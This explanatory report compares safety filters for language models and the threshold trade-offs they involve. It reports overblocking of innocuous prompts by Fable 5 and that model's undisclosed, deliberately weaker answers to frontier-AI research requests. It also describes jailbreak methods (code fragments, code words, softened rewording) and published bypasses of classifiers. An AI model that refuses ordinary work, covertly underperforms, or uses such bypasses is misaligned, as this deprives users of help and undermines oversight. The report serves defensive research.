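# Safety filters for language models: hard shields, harm classifiers and policy reweighting compared

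## What the three kinds of filter do, and how they are judged

A safety filter for a language model is any mechanism, in training or in use, meant to stop the model from delivering harmful text or taking harmful actions. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude explain chemistry, write software and answer medical questions, and some of that knowledge could also be used to hurt people. Developers limit harmful outputs in three main ways. They write an explicit rule that forbids certain outputs, they train a separate classifier to judge what passes between user and model, or they change the model's own probabilities so that harmful text becomes unlikely. In practice they combine several of these, because each fails in some cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this strategy defence-in-depth in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report.

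### How a model produces text, and how users get round its training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

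π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Researchers call π the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A company's written list of forbidden uses is often called a policy too, so "usage rules" is a clearer name for that list. Because the software draws responses at random, the same prompt can produce different responses on different tries. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and the draws are independent, the probability that it complies at least once in 100 tries is about 63%.

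The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the training that produces π into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular standards of behaviour. In post-training, they refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Most of a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from this second stage.

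A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks scatter fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it; others have the model answer in innocent code words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, focuses on universal jailbreaks, each a single method that works for the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain and draws out detailed answers. It does so because a non-expert trying to build, say, a chemical weapon could not check the science and would need reliable answers. The work also has many steps, and general knowledge is not enough for any of them, so the model would have to help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works for only one question provides little of this help. The sequel, *Constitutional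 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), requires success on only "a majority" of queries, so more attacks count as universal. This report's working definition of a universal jailbreak is one that works for most harmful requests in a domain.

### One formula for three filters

All three kinds of filter multiply the model's distribution by a weight w(x,y):

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · w(x,y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π(y|x) · w(x,y), summed over all responses y

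The divisor Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use this general form for many tasks besides safety. They point out that Z differs from prompt to prompt and that nobody can compute it exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response.

In a hard shield, w is 0 or 1 and comes from an explicit, checkable rule, such as a ban on responses that contain any string from a list or on agents deleting files outside a given folder. Engineers can write such rules by hand or derive the shield automatically from a formal specification, which is called shield synthesis. In a harm classifier, w is also 0 or 1, but it comes from a learned score s(x,y), with w = 0 whenever s exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers can see what a rule will miss by reading it, but they can find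 a classifier's errors only by testing it.

Policy reweighting uses a positive, graded weight, usually w = exp(r/β), where r is a reward that measures how acceptable the response is. A larger β weakens the reward's effect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this weight gives the exact optimum of the standard post-training objective. They put the binary weight in the same framework, using the example of a dialogue system that must never curse.

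To see what happens to the probability that a filter removes, suppose that a model would produce 900 harmless and 100 harmful responses in 1,000 draws from a given prompt and, for simplicity, that every filter recognises the harmful ones without error. For the graded weight, r is 0 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one, and β = 0.2, so a harmful response keeps exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of its original weight.

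| Treatment of 1,000 draws | Harmless | Harmful | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Weight 0 or 1, renormalised | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 0 or 1, with fallback | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Graded weight | 999.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Renormalising divides the forbidden responses' probability among the permitted responses in proportion to their original probabilities. The simplest way to do this is to discard any forbidden response and draw again until a permitted one appears. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that this resampling gives exactly the distribution in the formula. It takes 1/Z(x) draws on average, which is 1.1 in the example and 1,000 for a prompt that the model answers acceptably once in a thousand times.

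Deployed classifiers usually give the lost probability to a fallback instead of renormalising: a refusal, a cut-off answer, or an answer from a weaker model. The user then sees each permitted response with its original probability, π(y|x) · w(x,y), and the fallback with probability 1 − Z(x). A filter that judges only the prompt must use a fallback when it blocks. It gives every response the same weight, so a blocked prompt has Z(x) = 0 and there is nothing to renormalise. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines its prompt check as a switch that returns a fixed refusal when it fires. Otherwise, the system puts a short risk report before the user's prompt. This is also a kind of reweighting, because the report changes the model's probabilities, although nobody has chosen the weight explicitly.

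The values in the graded row of the table never reach zero, and this is true of fine-tuning in general. Kim and colleagues observe that fine-tuning leaves some probability on every sequence that had any before, so no method that relies on fine-tuning alone can enforce a strict ban. Whether the remaining probability is tolerable depends on the harm, since one offensive joke in 1,300 draws may be acceptable when one working recipe for a nerve agent is not. An attacker can also make a harmful output more likely with a jailbreak, which changes x and therefore the distribution from which the software draws.

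Another complication is that w applies to whole responses, while the model writes one token at a time. If a rule forbids the word "bad", deleting that token from the vocabulary at every step and renormalising the rest enforces the rule, but Kim and colleagues explain that this does not give the distribution in the formula. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, and continues with "bad" nine times in ten after A but never after B. Among the responses that obey the rule, only 9% begin with A. With token-by-token deletion, half of them do, because the ban takes effect only after A has been generated, and the response must then continue in a way that was unlikely under the original model. The correct factor for a partial response is the average final weight over all its possible continuations. Zhao and colleagues train a function to estimate this average because computing it is infeasible.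 The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues does something closely related, estimating after each token whether the complete response will be harmful.

Product names do not follow these distinctions. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes ShieldGemma as a family of safety classifiers and NeMo Guardrails as a configurable framework for conversational rules. By the definitions above, ShieldGemma is a harm classifier despite its name. NeMo Guardrails is harder to classify because, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes, it increasingly uses learned verifiers alongside its rules. "Guardrail" in the literature can mean any of the three families, so a product should be classified by where its w comes from.

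### The path of one request

Some filtering happens months before a user types a request. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that π never acquires the knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, this seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, and it is hard to be sure that every instance is gone from datasets this large. Developers then apply reweighting permanently during post-training. Both steps alter the model itself, while all later filtering belongs to the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and content processing.

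A prompt check can block a request before the model writes anything. During generation, software can reweight or delete candidate tokens at each step, and an activation probe, a very small classifier attached to the model's internal activations, can score the response as it forms. An output check may run alongside generation or wait for the full response. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues works at several of these stages. It first assesses the prompt alone, then the response in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt. This lets it recognise a code word that seems harmless in isolation.

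When a streaming check flags an output partway through, it can only block the rest, because the user has already read the beginning. Even that works only if the surrounding software stops the output immediately. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output, and an attack that had looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on those extra tokens.

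A classifier that does well at one point on this path can do badly at another. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how classifiers' verdicts change when retrieved documents are added to an exchange, as happens in many commercial systems. Adding documents reversed the verdict in an average of 10.9% of prompt checks and 8.4% of output checks. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust of the models tested at checking prompts and the least robust at checking outputs.

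Reviewing logs after a response is delivered can reveal a jailbreak in circulation, lead to an account being closed, and supply examples for the next version of the filter, but it is too late to block anything in the exchange under review.

### The criteria

Coverage is the share of harmful exchanges that a filter stops, counted across all the kinds of harm that matter. Published detection rates usually cover fewer kinds. Anthropic's two papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a classifier built for those may let fraud through. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) assigns every prompt one of four outcomes: blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. Of 720 harmful prompts, the system answered 527 without the filter and 17 with it. Most of these prompts are plainly worded, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks.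 The counts can also be wrong, because the keyword search that identified refusals classed an answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a filter blocks. The Jev filter, for example, stopped 24 safe prompts at the input. Most real use is benign, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) stresses, so even a small rate affects many people. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on live traffic, or 3,800 per million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million. Both figures only approximate the false-positive rate, because some of the refused or flagged exchanges may have been harmful.

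Delay consists of the wait for the first token and the extra time for each later token. A prompt check that must finish before generation begins adds its full running time to the wait for the first token, while an output check that needs the complete response prevents streaming. Delays vary widely among published filters. *Reflex-Guard* takes 100 milliseconds as the limit for real-time use. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which uses language-model agents to analyse the exchange, reports delays of 6.8 seconds for input checks and 3.6 seconds for output checks.

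Compute needs to be measured separately from delay, since a classifier that runs in parallel with the model can use a lot of compute and still cause hardly any delay. It is usually reported as overhead relative to the unfiltered model, which is 23.7% in the system of Sharma and colleagues. Reweighting by training takes a lot of compute once and then adds almost none per request.

Bypass resistance is the effort and skill needed to find a jailbreak that defeats the filter. Developers estimate it by red-teaming, in which people attack the system with permission. Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attacking queries and record the hours it takes to find one. An attack qualifies if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These figures depend on how many attempts the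 attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time.

When two filters run in sequence, the share of attacks that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the attacks the first missed. *GuardrailAgent* measures its output stage this way, testing it only on prompts the first stage missed. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests would underestimate the share that gets through when the same disguise fools both filters.

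The last criterion is how easy a filter is to update after a failure. An operator can change a rule in minutes. To change their classifier, Sharma and colleagues edit a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content, from which another model generates new training data. Retraining the main model is slower, and Xu and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with new jailbreaks. For open-weight models, which anyone may download, repair is hardly possible. The developer cannot recall a released copy, and whoever runs it can leave out any external filter, so the only protection that comes with the weights is what training has built into π.

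## Deciding what to block and where to set the threshold

Before training a harm classifier, the developer decides what it should block. The classifier then learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless according to a written description of that scope. A harm missing from the description gets through unless it resembles one that is included. The classifier's test set is unlikely to reveal the gap, because it usually follows the same description.

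### A published scope

Claude Fable 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When one fires, a weaker model answers instead. In July, after export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 for almost three weeks, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

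| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts); exploit development; escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
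| Benign use | Secure coding; patch management; reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Anthropic sorts activities by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. It prohibits some activities that are regular work for defenders, such as evading antivirus software, because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

High-risk dual use is harder to handle, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. The difference is whether the owner of the target system has agreed, and the text might not reveal that. In the formula for the three filters, the weight w depends only on the prompt x and the response y, so identical exchanges get identical verdicts whoever the user is. The operator needs information about the user that better training cannot supply, which is why Anthropic makes the treatment of this category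 depend on access controls.

The boundary also moves over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so a request can become less dangerous as competitors' models improve. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it first would have given an attacker a large advantage, but today every scanner detects it.

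Activities outside the cyber classifier's scope include fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, captcha solving, web scraping, and general financial or cryptocurrency crime. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not regard others as harmful. Letting a scam letter through is therefore not an error by the cyber classifier's standard, but it lowers the whole system's coverage if no other filter stops the letter.

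### The safety margin

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any threshold τ will let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones. Lowering τ catches more of the harmful requests but also blocks more of the harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets τ low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

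Blocking something that is probably harmless can be reasonable if the two errors differ enough in cost. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful exchange through, and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_block, or equivalently p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary block, the threshold for p is about 0.1%, so the operator should block even an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. C_miss is the weak point of this calculation, since nobody has a reliable estimate of how much one answer contributes to a biological attack.

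The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attack that lowers a request's score slightly may still leave it above τ, and an attack that only just succeeds may unblock nothing worse than the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says a bypass found by Amazon researchers was of the second kind. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but it names the models, so others can check its findings. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

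A wider margin does little to catch harmful requests that the classifier scores as clearly harmless. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote harmful requests in softer language and tested four text classifiers on them. Even with thresholds set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the classifiers missed more than a third of the requests that the target model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording.

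Developers can also reduce false positives by improving the classifier or narrowing its scope. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because Anthropic preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify exemptions for harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The announcement doesn't compare how many harmful queries the classifier missed before and after the change, so the 85% may partly reflect a narrower scope rather than a better classifier.

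Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence that a developer can reduce both errors together. Their first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Using the same constitution with improved methods, including a much longer list of permitted content, they reduced this to about 1.74%, and fewer of the attacks from the original red-teaming succeeded. However, the attackers had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison probably makes the later version look more robust than it is.

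### Evidence of overblocking

The margin affected users of Fable 5 within hours. A writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!". Another user could not get help with a résumé for a job in application security, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes the security researcher Valentina Palmiotti, who found that the model would not read a blog post related to her field. NBC News reported blocks on questions about cancer research and medical tests, according to Mediafax's *Noul model AI lansat de Anthropic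 a stârnit revoltă printre utilizatori*.

These are anecdotes, and people tend to post the most absurd cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such blocks happen. They also mix two kinds of failure. Almost all biology was blocked by design, so the classifier that stopped "What is protein?" was arguably following its rules, and the fault lay in how broad those rules were. The "hello!" block, by contrast, looks like a classification error. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* offers a possible explanation for such cases, that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. But the user who reported the "hello!" block had ruled out repository content, tool calls and file reads.

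Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. This per-session figure is hard to compare with a rate per exchange. If a session had 20 exchanges and blocks occurred independently, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean blocks in about 0.26% of exchanges, and some of those blocks would be correct. Refusals also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. The rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured was more noticeable on chemistry questions, which working chemists send often.

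Measured refusal rates are most informative when the same test includes requests that a filter should stop. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares how often three Claude models declined to engage with toxin sequences and with harmless ones:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

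Haiku 4.5 has almost no false positives because it hardly refuses anything. Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, and its apparent advantage on toxins may be chance, since the two models' confidence intervals overlap there. A refusal also does not prove that the model recognised a toxin. *RefusalBench* (2026) checks for models that refuse too little by including 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of the 19 models tested refused only 9% to 73% of these prompts, and in such models a low refusal rate on legitimate biology questions is weak evidence of good judgement.

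### Calibrating the threshold

Because C_miss is so uncertain, researchers often start by fixing the share of ordinary conversations they are willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A developer runs the classifier on these conversations, sorts the scores, and sets τ at the value that only 0.1% of them exceed. The developer then measures how many known attacks the classifier stops at that threshold. Using the same blocking rate makes classifiers comparable, because none can raise its recall (the share of harmful exchanges it catches) by blocking more ordinary conversations.

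When a system has several classifiers, their thresholds have to be set together. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The whole system's false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries could not exceed 5%.

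A rate calibrated on one set of conversations does not carry over exactly to another. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a threshold set at a 0.1% rate on WildChat led to refusals on 0.073% of production traffic for the older pair of classifiers and 0.038% for the exchange classifier. Both rates were below the target, but on other traffic they could be above it. Small samples also add noise. Only ten of 10,000 conversations lie above a 0.1% threshold, and chance can easily change that number by three. Sharma and colleagues reported a 0.38% rise in refusals, which was 19 conversations out of 5,000.

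A threshold tuned on one set of data can miss its target on new data. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used language models to detect phishing and spam, and tuned each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on one set of emails. On new emails from the same sources, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4% of the legitimate ones. It had returned only 11 different scores across the whole collection, so there were few places to set a threshold. A small fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 different scores flagged 0.8%.

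Their remedy is conformal calibration, which uses a separate set of n harmless examples. For a new exchange with score s, it computes

p = (1 + number of calibration examples scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

and blocks the exchange if p ≤ α, where α is the target false-positive rate. (This p is a rank among harmless examples, and says nothing directly about the probability of harm.) If new harmless exchanges resemble the calibration examples statistically, the false-positive rate is at most α on average. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples and a target of 0.05% requires 1,999.

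This method lowered Claude's false-positive rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to deploy. Calibration finds a valid threshold but doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell the two kinds of email apart. The guarantee is also sensitive to changes in harmless traffic when the target is very low. If that traffic shifts by a statistical distance ε, the bound on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε, so a 1% shift raises a guaranteed 0.1% to 1.1%.

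### Base rates and the choice of fallback

Even a very low false-positive rate can mean that nearly all blocks are mistakes, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, so 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless. A classifier with 95% recall blocks 95 of the harmful ones and misses five.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
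|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 38,000 | 0.25% |

Better recall hardly changes this. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges at the lower false-positive rate, the share of blocks that were correct would rise only to 2.0%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in the first row.

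The result depends heavily on the assumed frequency of harm, which is hard to know. If 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful, about two thirds of the blocks in the first row would be correct. Bista and colleagues worked with a far higher frequency, 2% phishing, and about 71% of their small classifier's flags were right at an ordinary threshold. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000, only about 1 in 800 of their classifier's flags would be right.

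If most blocked exchanges are harmless, the fallback should be acceptable to innocent users. Anthropic makes this argument for answering with a weaker Claude model, which it considers a far better experience than a refusal. A milder fallback also lowers C_block. If C_block falls to a tenth, the threshold for p falls to about a tenth, so the operator can use a wider margin. But the weaker model must be safe enough to receive the harmful requests too, and it helps only people whose work it can do. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

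The base rate is also a reason to tell users about the fallback. At launch, Fable 5 was to give deliberately less effective answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 exchanges in 10 million. A researcher flagged by mistake would have had no reason to distrust the answer or rephrase the question. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible. Users can now see when the model has switched and edit their message. They may still be charged for a request blocked by mistake, because as of September 2026 Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

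Severe measures need stronger evidence than one flag. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once, and a virologist's chance is much higher. Bista and colleagues use several thresholds for this reason. In their email system, a moderately suspicious message goes to an analyst, a more suspicious one to a specialist, and only the most extreme scores trigger an automatic block, which staff can reverse. A chat service could similarly switch to a weaker model at a low threshold, refuse at a higher one, and suspend accounts only after a person has reviewed repeated flags.

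### Scope in rules and rewards

Hard shields and policy reweighting also need someone to decide what counts as harmful. For a shield, that decision is the rule set. A rule that stops an agent from deleting files outside a given folder doesn't stop it from overwriting them or emailing them to a stranger, so a shield may enforce its rule perfectly and still have poor coverage. A shield has no τ to adjust, but choosing how broad to make a rule involves the same trade-off. Banning every text that contains the name of a toxin would block more recipes for poison, but it would also block a lot of medical advice.

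In policy reweighting, the reward r determines which responses become less likely. If nobody thought to penalise a kind of harm, those responses get the same reward as harmless ones, say r = 0. Their weight exp(r/β) is then 1, and they are as likely relative to harmless responses as they were before. A reward can also penalise harmless text by mistake, and a small β makes the mistake worse. Suppose that r is −1 for a harmful response and −0.2 for a useful answer about drug overdoses. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 makes harmful responses extremely rare, but it also reduces the useful answer from 37% of its original weight to less than 2%.

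This last kind of false positive is harder to count than a block because it triggers no filter and leaves no log entry. The model gives the useful answer less often, and the developer can detect the loss only by comparing its responses with those of the original model.

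## Reweighting the model's own probabilities, in training and during generation

Policy reweighting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). This weight comes from maximizing reward while keeping the model close to the original, because a model that moves too far loses fluency and learns to exploit errors in the reward.

### Deriving the weight

Let π be the original model and q any candidate to replace it. For a prompt x, the aim is to maximise

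J(q) = Σ q(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / π(y|x) )

where both sums run over all responses y. The first sum is the average reward that q earns. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, written KL(q‖π). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts more probability on responses that π rarely gives. The positive number β is the price of divergence, in units of reward.

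Because r equals β · log exp(r/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / [π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The term in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective becomes

J(q) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q‖π*)

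The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*. So π* is the best possible policy.

For any two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so reweighting changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). Suppose a harmful answer gets a reward of −1, every other answer gets 0, and β = 0.25. Reweighting then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−4), or about 0.018. If the original probability is 2%, the odds fall from 0.0204 (2 to 98) to 0.00037, which is a probability of about 0.04%, or one in about 2,700 draws.

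Now suppose an attacker finds a prompt that raises the original probability to 90%, which is odds of 9. The reweighting lowers the odds to 0.165, a probability of about 14%, so an attacker who tries ten times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker's prompt raised the log-odds by 6.1, and the reweighting lowered them by 4. That reduction is fixed, while the attacker can keep looking for prompts that raise the log-odds further. Graded weights therefore lower the risk on ordinary traffic, where nobody has selected the prompts for their effect, but they guarantee nothing against prompts an attacker has chosen.

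A smaller β would help against this prompt. Bringing 90% down to 0.04% would require an exponent of about −10, which means a β of about 0.1. But a smaller β also magnifies every mistake in the reward, and a stronger prompt would overcome it too.

A policy can even score higher on this objective by leaving some harmful answers in place. On the ordinary prompt, π* scores −0.00496. A policy that never gave the harmful answer would score −0.00505, because removing the last 0.04% would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward.

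### Approximating the formula by training

Nobody can compute Z(x), so developers approximate π* by training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices. They usually assume that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to increase J.

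Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the model directly on comparisons, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the original model and lowering the other's.

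Both methods only approximate π*. They train on a sample of prompts, and the reweighting may be much weaker on a jailbreak that resembles none of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence for an ideal reward, but real training has to use a reward model that makes mistakes. The 14% in the example is optimistic because it assumes a reward that detects the harmful answer under any prompt and training that reaches the optimum.

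A single reward also forces the developer to decide how much helpfulness is worth how much harm. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF to avoid fixing that exchange rate in advance. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, a paper on training a model to suit its filter, describe the method as constrained optimisation with separate models for reward and cost. The developer maximises helpfulness R on condition that the average harm C stays below a limit d. The solution has the same form as before, with R − λC in place of r:

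π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp( (R(x,y) − λ · C(x,y)) / β )

The developer sets a limit on average harm, and training adjusts the penalty λ to meet it, raising λ while the average is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below. But because the limit applies to an average over prompts, a model can meet it and still answer some prompts harmfully. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces an answer with a harm score of 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.001, well below a limit of 0.01, yet an attacker can use that one prompt to get a harmful answer every time.

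### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

For several years developers mainly trained models to decide whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's researchers found that this made the outcome depend too much on how a request was worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model in two ways for the same electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

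OpenAI's safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the usage rules for the relevant kind of harm and then answers in full, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines and suggests alternatives. OpenAI trains the new model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions and now depend on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier.

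In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer gets the reward

r = h · s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the usage rules, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6, and a curt refusal with h = 0.2 earns 0.2. The helpfulness score also credits answers that explain a refusal well or point to a safe alternative, so the model can earn a high reward even when it should not do what the user asked.

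The product is less strict than a ban, because a fully helpful answer with a slight violation, say s = 0.7, gets a higher reward than the safe overview. Also, because r always lies between 0 and 1, the reweighting can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β), if training uses the objective derived above.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain is built into the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. On malicious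 prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe, though the additional failures were probably of low severity.

The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe-completions, to o3, which was trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

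Language models did this grading, but human reviewers reached similar conclusions. The reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's answer more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic, including ordinary misuse, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the prompts came from normal use and nobody adapted them to the new training.

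### Removing dangerous text from the training data

Reward training makes the model less likely to output dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Filtering the pre-training data gives dangerous documents a weight of zero, so π doesn't learn from them. Anthropic has tried this with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

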